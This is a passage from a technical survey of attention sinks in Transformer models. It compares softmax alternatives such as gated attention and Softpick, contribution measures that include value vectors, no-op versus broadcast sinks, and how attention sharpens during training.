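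$$\frac{\exp(s_j)}{e^b + Z} = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{e^b + Z} = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{Z}\cdot\sigma(\log Z - b).$$

The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. The second is a sigmoid gate between 0 and 1 that is the same for every token in the row. A learned sink term therefore leaves the ratios between tokens unchanged and scales the head's whole output. The gate is close to 0 when all the scores are well below $b$.

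The weight missing from the row, $1 - \sigma(\log Z - b)$, is the weight on the invisible extra token. A heatmap of the visible tokens can therefore look free of sinks even though the head is idle just as often. The sink has moved to the extra token, as it did when Gu and colleagues added an extra key. Sinks on the first token can also survive the change. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) measured them in gpt-oss and strengthened them by editing the vectors in an earlier layer.

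Gated attention keeps softmax and adds a separate gate after it. In its basic form, the head's output becomes

$$\text{head}'_i = \sigma(x_i W^G)\odot \text{head}_i,$$

where $W^G$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The gate depends on the vector of the attending token, whereas a learned sink term depends on how well the row's tokens match the query. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models with such gates on 3.5 trillion tokens. They found no attention sinks either in a standard model or in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. They attribute this to the gates being mostly close to zero, and said that they would release the models.

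The softmax weights in a gated model still sum to one, but the sinks vanish, so this constraint alone does not produce them. Sinks form when a head's weights must sum to one and the head has no other way to output nothing.

Softpick, which Zuhri and colleagues propose, changes both parts of the fraction:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(e^{s_j}-1)}{\sum_k |e^{s_k}-1|}.$$

Softpick gives a token with a score of zero or less a weight of exactly zero, but a negative score still adds to the denominator. In the toy row, with scores of 0, 1, 3 and 1, Softpick gives "dogs" a weight of 0.85. If every score is 2 lower, that weight falls to 0.45 and the other tokens get zero, while softmax gives "dogs" 0.76 in both cases. If every score is negative, all the Softpick weights are zero.

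To compare the methods, Zuhri and colleagues trained 340-million-parameter models for 10,000 steps each. The two columns below show results for the same models at different thresholds.

| Method | Sink rate, threshold 0.2 | Sink rate, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 47.97% | 34.89% |
| Softmax without negative scores | 33.08% | 25.60% |
| Softmax with an added 1 | 24.38% | 16.36% |
| Learned sink term | 19.34% | 8.78% |
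| Gated attention | 5.00% | 2.00% |
| Softpick | 0.02% | 0.00% |

The method in the second row gives no weight to tokens with negative scores but makes the remaining weights sum to one. It reduced sinks much less than the methods that let a head's output shrink to zero.

The table makes three of the methods look somewhat better than they are. Zuhri and colleagues averaged the raw weights, whereas Gu and colleagues had first rescaled each row to sum to one. Rows with an added 1, a learned sink term or Softpick can total much less than one, which lowers the first token's average even if that token gets most of the row's weight. Gated attention has no such advantage, so its 2% is the more convincing result. The added 1 was also less effective here than in the experiment by Kaul and colleagues, who used a different model and measured the share of attention rather than the share of heads.

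In longer training runs, Softpick had a sink rate of zero at both thresholds, while softmax models of the same sizes had rates of 63.4% (340 million parameters) and 15.0% (1.8 billion) at the 0.3 threshold. The smaller Softpick model performed about as well as its softmax counterpart, but the larger one was clearly worse, with a perplexity of 17.87 on Wikipedia text compared with 15.10 for softmax. One possible reason is that a head with only negative scores can stop working. At the end of training, 20.9% of the heads in the larger Softpick model produced almost no output on at least 95% of tokens.

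None of this necessarily helps with dispersion in long texts. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* reports that a sink term that grew with the length of the text barely improved retrieval, whereas multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents was effective.

### The case that sinks are useful

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks help the model, whereas much of this research treats them as a defect to remove. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and with enough layers or a long enough text, the tokens' vectors become too similar to be useful. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing. Attending to a sink slows over-mixing because the sink token contributes little.

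Their theoretical argument is a bound on how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can alter the vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(1)}\bar\alpha^{(2)}\cdots\bar\alpha^{(L)}.$$

$C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each path is a route from $i$ to $j$ through the layers, and $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the attention weight on its step through layer $\ell$, summed over heads, with an extra term for the residual stream when the path stays at the same token. If most of the weight goes to the first token, little is left for paths between other tokens, so the bound is smaller. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller effect.

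The bound suggests that sinks should be more common in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total number of tokens, but in sequences of different lengths. With sequences of 128 tokens there were almost no sinks, and with longer sequences there were many more. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8 rose with size:

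| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

Both results fit the over-mixing account, but they also fit simpler explanations. A larger model may have more specialised heads, each useful on only a minority of tokens. In a longer text, a head without a sink would average over more irrelevant tokens.

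Barbero and colleagues also changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the effect spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much further when they removed the special token that normally starts every text and acts as the sink. Some of this extra spread may have occurred because removing the token stopped the model from working properly. In one of their own small models, trained with such a token always present, removing it lowered the sink rate from 90.8% to 0.05% but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

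The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is a more specific example of a useful sink. Barbero and colleagues compare its two modes to an if-else statement. In their example, the opening token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head changes little except after an apostrophe. Its sink is part of a rule about apostrophes that the head learned from text.

A head may be active only on certain types of text. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) describe head 26 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, which attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia articles but to many different tokens on GitHub code. Someone who looked only at its heatmaps for prose could easily conclude that it does nothing. Other heads seem to be idle more generally. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* tested heads by intervening on the models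 and found that, on average, more than 12% were inactive.

Some sinks do more than switch a head off. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) found sinks on later tokens that add the same mark to every token attending to them. Later layers may use this mark to tell groups of tokens apart.

The argument that sinks are useful is compatible with the experiments that remove them. Sigmoid and gated models can limit mixing by making a head's output small, so they don't need a sink to do it. A softmax model may have no other way to limit mixing, and deleting its sink after training can do serious harm. The experiments do contradict the stronger claim by Barbero and colleagues that sinks are necessary for learning from long texts, at least if that claim covers models that have gates or don't use softmax.

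### What remains when the sinks are gone

Removing sinks makes heatmaps easier to read, but it doesn't show that the remaining cells reflect meaning or grammar. A head that always attends to the previous token has no sink and ignores the text's content. It can keep the same pattern under sigmoid attention or Softpick. Researchers still need a positional baseline to rule out such a head.

More than 95% of the weights in Softpick's attention maps are exactly zero. Zuhri and colleagues describe the maps as more legible than softmax's, a judgment they made by eye on three short texts. Softpick's sharper maps did not consistently come with better retrieval. When the 340-million-parameter models had to find a passkey in a text of about 2,000 tokens, softmax succeeded 97% of the time and Softpick 91%. At about 3,000 tokens, softmax succeeded 73% of the time and Softpick 75%.

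It is also hard to say what a particular softmax head would have done without softmax, because the softmax and Softpick models were trained separately and heads with the same number may have learned different functions. Zuhri and colleagues compare head 4 in layer 10 of their two smaller models. The softmax head attends mostly to the first token, while the Softpick head gives no weight to anything in one text and attends to a few specific tokens in the other two, but this difference may not come only from removing the sink. The sink rate avoids this problem because it describes the whole model.

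In gated models, the softmax weights behind a closed gate still sum to one, but they have no effect on the output. A heatmap could therefore show a large weight between a verb and its subject that the model doesn't use. To interpret that weight, a reader would also need to see the gate.

A better test of learned dependencies would be to train several models with softmax and several with sigmoid attention, then score all their heads against the same parsed sentences. If heads that track grammatical objects appeared equally often in both groups and beat the positional baseline by similar margins, softmax could not explain them.

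## Measurements that include the value vectors

A large attention weight can have little effect even in an ordinary softmax model, because a head multiplies each weight by a value vector before summing the results. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.05, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. The first token adds a vector of length 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the second adds one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second token's vector is about 11 times as long, even though its weight is one-ninth of the first's.

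### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, introduced a way to correct for this. Write $\tilde v_j = v_j W^O$ for token $j$'s value vector after the output matrix. What the head adds to the residual stream is then

$$a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j,$$

and they measure a token's contribution by the length, or norm, of its term in the sum, $\alpha_{ij}\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert$. The output can never be longer than these lengths added together. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses an inequality of this kind to explain why attending to tokens with very short value vectors amounts to a no-op.

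Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to the 144 heads of the smaller BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The markers that open and separate passages had large weights, as Clark and colleagues had reported, and so did punctuation. But all these tokens generally contributed little. The heads that gave the separator the most weight tended to have the shortest vectors for it, which largely offset the large weights.

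| Token attended to | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| Separator marker | −0.69 |
| Opening marker | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

This supports Clark and colleagues' suggestion that BERT attends to the separator as a no-op. The correction is smaller for most other tokens. The standard deviation of the vector lengths within a typical head was 22% of their mean.

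BERT also seems to use its value vectors to reduce the influence of common words. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its value vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. A heatmap of the weights would therefore not show most of this effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether the correction makes attention agree better with human judgement. They trained a German-to-English translation model five times. For each English word, they took the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution as the match, and compared the matches with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using contributions, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, an established alignment program. Much of the improvement came from discounting the end-of-sentence marker, which had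 large weights and short vectors.

Changing which output word each row was matched with affected the error rates more than including the value vectors did. When the model has just read "a" and is about to produce "student", heads in early layers attend to "ein" (German for "a"), while heads in later layers attend to "Schüler" ("student"). The error rates above come from matching each row with the word the model has just read. When Kobayashi and colleagues matched each row with the word about to be produced, the best layer's error rate was 47.7% using weights and 41.4% using contributions.

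### Adding direction

The length of each weighted value vector can still mislead, because these vectors can cancel each other out. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.4, with value vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and a third has a weight of 0.2 and the value vector (0, 1). The first two weighted vectors each have a length of 0.8 and the third has a length of 0.2, but the first two cancel, so the output is (0, 0.2), which comes entirely from the third token.

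Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for direction by measuring how much of each term points the same way as the output. For one head with output $a_i$, they take the dot product of each term with $a_i$ and divide by the output's squared length:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{a_i \cdot \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert^2}.$$

The terms add up to $a_i$, so the contribution weights in a row add up to $a_i \cdot a_i / \lVert a_i\rVert^2 = 1$. Writing the dot product as the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors gives

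$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert a_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(a_i, \tilde v_j).$$

A contribution weight is therefore the attention weight times the relative length of the value vector times its alignment with the output. It is negative if the value vector points away from the output. To compare tokens across heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone replace $a_i$ with the summed output of all the heads in the layer.

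In the toy row for "bark", where the output was (0.94, 1.62), "dogs" has an attention weight of 0.76 but a contribution weight of 0.91. The token "Both" has an attention weight of 0.04 but a contribution weight of only 0.02. Its value vector is twice as long as those of "old" and "bark", but it contributes less than its attention weight suggests because the vector points mostly away from the output.

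One weakness of contribution weights is that they describe a token's part in the existing output, which can differ a great deal from the effect of removing the token. In the example with two opposite vectors, the first token has a contribution weight of zero, but removing it would change the output from (0, 0.2) to (−0.8, 0.2).

### Tests that remove tokens

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested contribution weights on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, using mathematics problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens. They scored every token in each head and layer by its average contribution to later positions. Then they set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero and measured how much the model's perplexity changed. If the measure is good, zeroing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and zeroing the bottom ones should raise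 it very little.

On the mathematics problems, contribution weights did best on both tests in all four models and at every removal rate. Attention weights alone did worst. Multiplying them by the length of the value vectors helped, and adding direction brought the largest improvement. Results on the web pages were similar, except on part of the DeepSeek-7B curve. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on question-answering tasks at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined which tokens to remove.

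To find out which factor matters most, they scored each combination of factors from 0 to 1 by how much of the variation in LLaMA-3.1-8B's contribution weights it explained. All three factors multiplied together would score 1 by definition.

| Factors multiplied together | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight only | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight, relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
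| Attention weight, alignment | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length, alignment | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For ordinary tokens, the attention weight is informative but accounts for less than half of the variation. For the first token it is nearly useless. On average the first token had an attention weight of 0.708 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and a contribution weight of 0.142. (Cunningham and Muça Cirone give identical figures for the 3B model, so one set may be a copying error. For the 1B model the figures are 0.632 and 0.243.)

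In their main removal tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not remove attention sinks, which they identified as tokens whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector of the marker that opens the text. They explain that removing sinks would put the measures based on attention weights at a disadvantage. When they allowed sinks to be removed in an appendix, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the highest contribution weights harmed the models more gradually.

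They interpret the collapse as a failure of attention weights, which wrongly rank sinks as the most important tokens. But in their own test, a measure succeeds if removing its top tokens does great harm, and by that standard attention weights did better here. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, also deteriorated early when they removed the tokens that most of the measures ranked lowest. The tests are good evidence that contribution weights rank ordinary tokens better, but they do not show that a token with a small contribution weight can be removed without harm.

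### Whether sinks oppose other tokens

According to Cunningham and Muça Cirone, sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the value vectors of other tokens, which average about 0.2 with one another. Attending to the first token therefore cancels part of what the other tokens add.

This changes how a head can reach its smallest output. Let $\alpha$ be the sink's weight, $s$ its value vector and $w$ the average of the other value vectors, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention. The head's output is $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)w$, and its squared length is

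$$\alpha^2\lVert s\rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,s\cdot w + (1-\alpha)^2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

If $s$ and $w$ point in partly opposite directions, the middle term is negative and the output is shortest at a sink weight below 1. For example, if $s$ has length 0.2, $w$ has length 0.45 and their cosine similarity is −0.45, the output reaches its minimum length of 0.14 at a sink weight of about 0.75, compared with 0.20 when the sink takes all the weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that $\lVert w\rVert$ and $s\cdot w$ stay roughly constant within a head, so the formula predicts the output's length fairly well from the sink's weight alone.

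They suggest that the opposition cancels drift, which arises when many tokens with tiny weights have value vectors that point in similar directions and add up to a sizeable output. When they set the sink's value vector to zero in one head, all the short outputs moved into the range of directions typical of ordinary tokens. If this explanation holds generally, the opposing vector is a learned response to softmax.

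They also gradually shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30, while computing each layer's attention weights as usual. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector became shorter, so the model does use what the first token adds.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, found less evidence that the sink plays an active role. The first token's value vector was close to zero in several language models, and setting it exactly to zero barely reduced performance. A sink with a zero value vector acts as a gate, much like the learned sink term described earlier. For example, a sink weight of 0.9 shrinks the output to a tenth of what it would be if the head attended only to the other tokens. Su and colleagues list the cause of these short value vectors as an open question. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) reports that a sink's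 vector contains a fixed component that the value matrix maps almost to zero, which may partly explain them.

### One stripe, two mechanisms

A sink appears on a heatmap as a vertical stripe, whatever its value vector is. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that the stripe can come from a no-op or a "broadcast". In a broadcast, the sink has a value vector of ordinary length, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink.

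They first prove that if a head puts almost all its weight on one token (the sink) and still outputs almost nothing, the sink's value vector must be close to zero, because the other tokens' value vectors get too little weight to cancel it. For instance, if the sink always gets at least 90% of the weight and the outputs are at most 5% as long as the longest value vector, the sink's value vector is at most 17% as long as the longest one.

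The second result is that if nearly all the weight goes to one token with a sizeable value vector, every token's update is approximately a multiple of that vector, so the matrix of updates has a rank of about one. Adding exactly the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so a broadcast doesn't necessarily make them more alike.

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on a task for each mechanism. In the no-op task, a single head had to leave some of 32 tokens unchanged and cancel the rest to zero. The tokens that needed no change gave 99.3% of their attention to a dedicated first token, while the others gave it 1.2%. The first token's value vector had a length of 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens. Setting this vector to zero left the error at 0.019, while replacing it with an ordinary value vector raised the error to 0.500. The attention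 weights were the same in both tests, so the near-zero value vector made the large weights harmless.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to pick out one token, which varied from input to input, and add a rotated copy of it to every position. Both layers gave that token more than 90% of their attention. Replacing its value vector in the second layer alone with the corresponding one from another input made the model broadcast the other input's content, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 between the actual and the expected change. The same replacement in the first layer alone gave a similarity of only 0.16. Setting the value vector to zero did great harm in either layer, but only the second layer directly carried the content that reached the output, and the attention weights alone could not have shown this difference.

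They then looked for both mechanisms in DINOv2, a family of vision Transformers trained on unlabeled images, and found both in the largest model. For each sink in that model, they measured the length of its value vector relative to the others and the rank of the head's updates. The sinks formed two groups. One, mostly in early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and updates with a rank of about one.

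Interventions on trained vision models confirmed the difference. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero hardly changed the model's final representation of the image, but replacing that vector with an ordinary one did change it. For broadcast sinks, setting the value vector to zero changed the representation substantially, while replacing it with the value vector of a sink from a different image had a much smaller effect. These sinks therefore broadcast largely the same content for every image, so the stripe can affect the representation without carrying much information about the image.

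Language models may also have both kinds of sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions.

### Registers and gates

Registers are extra tokens that designers add to a vision Transformer's image patches and discard at the end. They start from learned vectors that do not depend on the image, and give the model somewhere to store and exchange information. In the largest DINOv2 model with four registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers took over nearly all the sink attention from the image patches and the token that summarises the image. Most of these register sinks were no-ops, and a smaller group were broadcasts. Registers therefore clear the stripes from the image part of the heatmap, but the model still uses sinks.

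Gates had a different effect in the vision Transformers that Fesser and colleagues trained with and without a gate on the attention output. They counted a token as a sink when at least 90% of the tokens each placed half or more of their attention on it. The "separate pathway" in the table below pools all the tokens into one vector and returns it to each of them, while a penalty discourages attention from doing the same.

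| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Separate pathway with penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gate and separate pathway with penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

The gate removed the no-op sinks and increased the number of broadcast sinks about fortyfold. A gate replaces the no-op, but it gives the model no new way to send the same vector to every token. The model with the fewest sinks was also the least accurate, so the number of sinks does not reliably indicate a model's quality.

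The increase in broadcast sinks is better established than the loss of no-op sinks. When Fesser and colleagues counted only sinks that received at least half of every token's attention, the standard model had 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate had almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still rose from 0.02 to 1.56 per image. Each figure comes from a single training run, and even 3.80 sinks per image is about 1% of the 368 heads they examined.

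These results seem to contradict those of Qiu and colleagues, who found no sinks in gated language models. The difference may be partly because vision Transformers have no causal mask, so any patch can collect information from the whole image and send it to every other patch. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so it has no information to collect from other tokens. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly.

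### Whether passive and active sinks conflict

The accounts of passive and active sinks can both be right. The proof that a no-op sink needs a value vector near zero applies when the sink takes almost all the weight. The cancellation that Cunningham and Muça Cirone describe is strongest at intermediate weights, when the other tokens still contribute enough for cancellation to matter. The same head could therefore use its sink passively on some tokens and actively on others.

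Calling a sink "passive" can mean either that it carries no information about the text or that it has no effect on the output. If every text opens with the same marker, the causal mask keeps the marker's value vector the same across texts. A sink on that marker then carries no information about the text, but it can still shift the output by a fixed vector in proportion to its weight. The broadcast sinks in vision models behave similarly, since their value vectors are nearly interchangeable between images.

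Studies still disagree about how much a language model's performance drops when the first token's value vector is set to zero. Fu and colleagues report almost no drop, while Cunningham and Muça Cirone report a steady rise in perplexity. They could both be right if the rise is small or if the effect differs between models. The collapse in the removal tests does not resolve this disagreement, because those tests covered every layer and also removed other tokens.

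Experiments that redirect attention away from a sink cannot show whether the sink's own contribution matters either. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that two models that process sound and video performed worse when their sinks were suppressed, and concludes that the sinks' keys carry useful information. But the attention moves to other tokens, so the head starts adding their value vectors. In the no-op task, redirecting attention raised the error from 0.019 to 0.144, although the sink itself contributed almost nothing. To test the sink's contribution, researchers need to change its value vector and leave the attention weights alone.

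### One layer at a time

Contribution weights and vector lengths describe what a head or a layer adds to the residual stream, but that addition may have little influence on the model's final answer. It may be small compared with the vector already in the stream, and later layers may not use it or may cancel it out. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended their measure to include the residual stream and the step that rescales vectors between layers. They found that in models like BERT, attention between tokens affects the resulting vectors less than researchers had assumed. They suggest this is why discarding learned attention patterns often does little harm.

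## What sharpening shows: attention that concentrates during or after training

An untrained Transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, and training makes many of its heads much sharper. This sharpening alone doesn't show that the model has learned which words belong together, because a row of attention weights can become sharper while the same token keeps the most weight. A head can also switch from one token to another without becoming sharper.

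The toy sentence "Both old dogs bark" can show both cases. The table gives the attention row for "bark" in two imaginary heads, early and late in training.

| Head and stage | Both | old | dogs | bark | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, early | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 1.22 |
| Head A, late | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Head B, early | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Head B, late | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

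Both heads end up with the same row. Head A's scores doubled, from (0, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) to (0, 1, 3, 1), which left its ranking of the tokens unchanged. Head B's highest score moved from "Both" to "dogs" during training. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the weights, not on which tokens have them, so it falls in head A and stays the same in head B, although only head B's ranking changed.

Rescaling the scores separates the two cases. Halving head A's late scores reproduces its early row exactly, so only the magnitude of its scores changed. Multiplying head B's late scores by a positive constant never reproduces its early row. Entropy also falls when a head develops an attention sink, even though the head may then add less to the output.

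### Scores that keep growing

In some heads, the scores keep growing until late in training. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026) reports this growth in Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models with public checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The paper measures the magnitude of a head's scores by their standard deviation, $\beta$. In some heads of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, $\beta$ grew roughly as the cube root of training time $\tau$, defined as the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

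Their explanation comes from a simplified model in which a softmax must learn to give one option nearly all the weight. Training soon gets the ranking right, and after that only $\beta$ still has to grow. Let $g$ be the gap between the two highest scores, divided by $\beta$. The second option then has $e^{-\beta g}$ times the weight of the first, which is a sizeable share only if $g$ is smaller than about $1/\beta$. If the data contain near ties, the proportion of such inputs shrinks as $1/\beta$, and so does the loss $L$. Gradient descent then gives

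$$\frac{d\beta}{d\tau} \propto -\frac{dL}{d\beta} \propto \frac{1}{\beta^2}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \beta \propto \tau^{1/3}, \quad L \propto \tau^{-1/3}.$$

At a constant learning rate, doubling the scores takes eight times as much training. Head A's scores doubled, which raised its weight on "dogs" from 0.51 to 0.76.

The part of a language model's loss that training can remove also shrinks at about this rate, and Liu and colleagues propose that this is because attention sharpens slowly. The final softmax, which turns the model's output into probabilities for the next token, could also have been the reason. To test this, they took the final softmax out of the loss by training a 160-million-parameter model to match another model's outputs before that softmax. The spread of the outputs soon stopped growing, but the scores in some attention heads kept growing at close to the predicted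 rate.

This is good evidence that attention scores can grow throughout training, but it concerns the size of the scores rather than where attention goes. In the simplified model, a heatmap would keep getting darker long after the softmax had learned which option to choose. The spread of the scores cannot show whether the rankings in Pythia's heads settle as early. The sharpest heads were in the later layers, and some of their sharpness may come from attention sinks.

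### Upper layers that sharpen too early

Attention that sharpens too soon can make a model worse. Zhu and colleagues trained a 20-layer GPT-style model with 270 million parameters and found that attention in the upper half of the layers became sharp after only 3% of training. They argue that the heads in those layers were matching tokens on features that the lower layers had not finished learning.

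Softmax makes such a mistake hard to correct. The effect of a token's score on its own weight is

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j(1-\alpha_j),$$

which is 0.19 for a token with a weight of 0.25 but only 0.01 for one with a weight of 0.01. Once a head gives nearly all its weight to the wrong token, the training signal that could raise the right one is very weak.

To test their account, Zhu and colleagues used a quarter of the normal learning rate for the query and key matrices in the upper ten layers early in training. They restored the normal rate once the lower layers gave enough attention to earlier occurrences of the current token, a sign that these layers had begun to support copying. They used the normal rate for all other parameters throughout.

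| Measure | Normal training | Upper queries and keys slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Final perplexity, average of three runs | 26.80 | 26.30 |
| Share of training completed when upper attention became sharp | 3% | 20% |
| Rise in perplexity when upper attention is made uniform, at 3% of training | 82.3 | 0.35 |
| The same rise at the end of training | 146.1 | 17.4 |

In the last two rows, the upper queries and keys are set to zero, which makes all the scores equal. The slowed model also reached the normal model's final loss with 13% fewer training tokens. Halving the whole model's learning rate instead raised the final perplexity to 31.42, so slower learning in general does not explain the gain.

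The gain was smaller in a 700-million-parameter model (0.13) and nearly vanished in a LLaMA-style model (0.02). Zhu and colleagues trace most of the LLaMA-style model's smaller gain to gated feedforward layers, which multiply two signals and so pass on less of a feature that has not yet stabilised. Since gated layers are widely used, many current models may largely avoid the problem.

The model with sharper upper attention, and with far greater dependence on it, predicted worse. So neither sharpness nor dependence shows that a head attends to the best tokens. The measurements of the upper layers covered their scores, their entropy and the model's dependence on them, but not which tokens they attended to, so the claim that they had settled on poor matches is plausible but supported only indirectly.

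### Syntactic attention and grammatical ability in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tracked where attention lands during training and then changed it. They trained 12-layer BERT models from scratch, with three random seeds per setting, and analysed the first 300,000 steps. They studied "syntactic attention structure", the tendency of particular heads to attend from a word to its grammatical parent and dependents.

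They adapted Clark and colleagues' method to measure this structure, choosing the best head for each relation and combining the results into an unlabeled attachment score (UAS). They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model scores each sentence by predicting every token from the rest. It is right if the grammatical sentence scores higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

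The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The UAS jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy began its own sharp rise soon afterwards. To date each change, Chen and colleagues found the step at which the slope of a curve $f$ increased most:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \Big( [f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)] \Big).$$

A sudden jump can come from the way a measure is defined, because a small change in the weights may change many words from wrong to right at once. Chen and colleagues therefore also tracked the average attention weight on grammatical neighbours, which also rose abruptly. But that average can also rise when heads become sharper without changing which words they favour.

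The UAS is better evidence of placement, although their version does not fully rule out an effect of temperature. For each word, it picks the partner with the largest weight in either direction, so it compares weights from different rows. Lowering the temperature can change which partner it picks, because two tied tokens in one row stay at 0.5 each while a weight of 0.4 in another row can rise to nearly 1.

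### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention

The order of these jumps does not prove that syntactic attention caused the rise in grammatical ability. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss, known as a regularizer:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}, \qquad \gamma_{ij} = \max_{h} \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_{h} \alpha^{(h)}_{ji}.$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's usual loss for predicting hidden words, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$ according to an automatic parser, and each maximum covers all heads in all layers. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatical neighbours, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. In "Both old dogs bark", the sum covers three pairs: "dogs" with "Both", "dogs" with "old", and "bark" with "dogs". Because the formula takes the maximum, a single head that attends strongly within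 a pair incurs most of the penalty.

The table gives the results after 100,000 and 300,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which each model was trained further.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 | GLUE, 100,000 | BLiMP, 100,000 | Loss, 300,000 | GLUE, 300,000 | BLiMP, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
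| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, neither jump clearly appeared, and BLiMP accuracy stayed well below normal. They conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. This is a little too strong, because the suppressed models still did better than guessing, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it is missing.

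Promoting syntactic attention throughout training did not clearly improve grammatical ability, and it made the loss and the GLUE results much worse. Grammatical ability may need only a minimum level of syntactic attention. In these models, BLiMP accuracy jumped before UAS levelled off, which fits this idea.

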